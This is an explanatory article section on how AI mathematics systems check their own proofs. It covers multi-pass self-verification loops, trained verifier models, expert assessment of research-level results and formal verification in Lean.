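### Who checks the proofs?

A majority vote doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs may have little text in common. Systems that write proofs therefore need a way to judge each attempt, such as a frozen model, a trained model or a proof checker.

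In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), Huang and Yang used publicly available models to write, check and repair solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and reached the gold-medal level. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the loop for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked its own proofs. The software returned a proof once it had passed five checks. After a failed check, the model looked for mistakes, repaired them and started the checks again. A run ended without a solution after ten failures in a row, and the software could start up to 100 runs per problem in parallel. For two of the harder test problems, no run produced a proof that the model would accept.

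Requiring five passes makes the judge much stricter. Suppose one check accepts 30% of faulty proofs and 90% of sound ones. If the checks were independent, five in a row would accept 0.2% of faulty proofs and 59% of sound ones. But a model that overlooks a gap once will often overlook it again, as Buvanesh and colleagues found with repeated scoring. Running the loop 100 times also gives a faulty proof more chances to get through.

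For DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, another to verify them and a third to check the verifier's work, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The results are therefore evidence about models trained to judge proofs.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is closer to self-evaluation. Its generator, verifier and reviser all run on Gemini Deep Think and work in ordinary language. It can search the web and use external tools to check calculations (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026), so its verdicts don't depend only on what the model learned in training.

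Human experts have judged some of these systems' results on research problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 test in which eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. A majority of the assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six lemmas, and experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct. These figures measure the whole systems' performance, but not how often their own checks let a wrong proof through.

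With a proof checker, readers don't have to trust a model's verdict on each step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program can check every inference. In August 2026, OpenAI released results from its Astra model on ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate.

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) gives an example of such a check. Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, Claude Code translated it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and Lean's checking program verified the result, a guarantee neither model could give alone. A person still has to check that the Lean statement is the one the mathematicians meant to prove.
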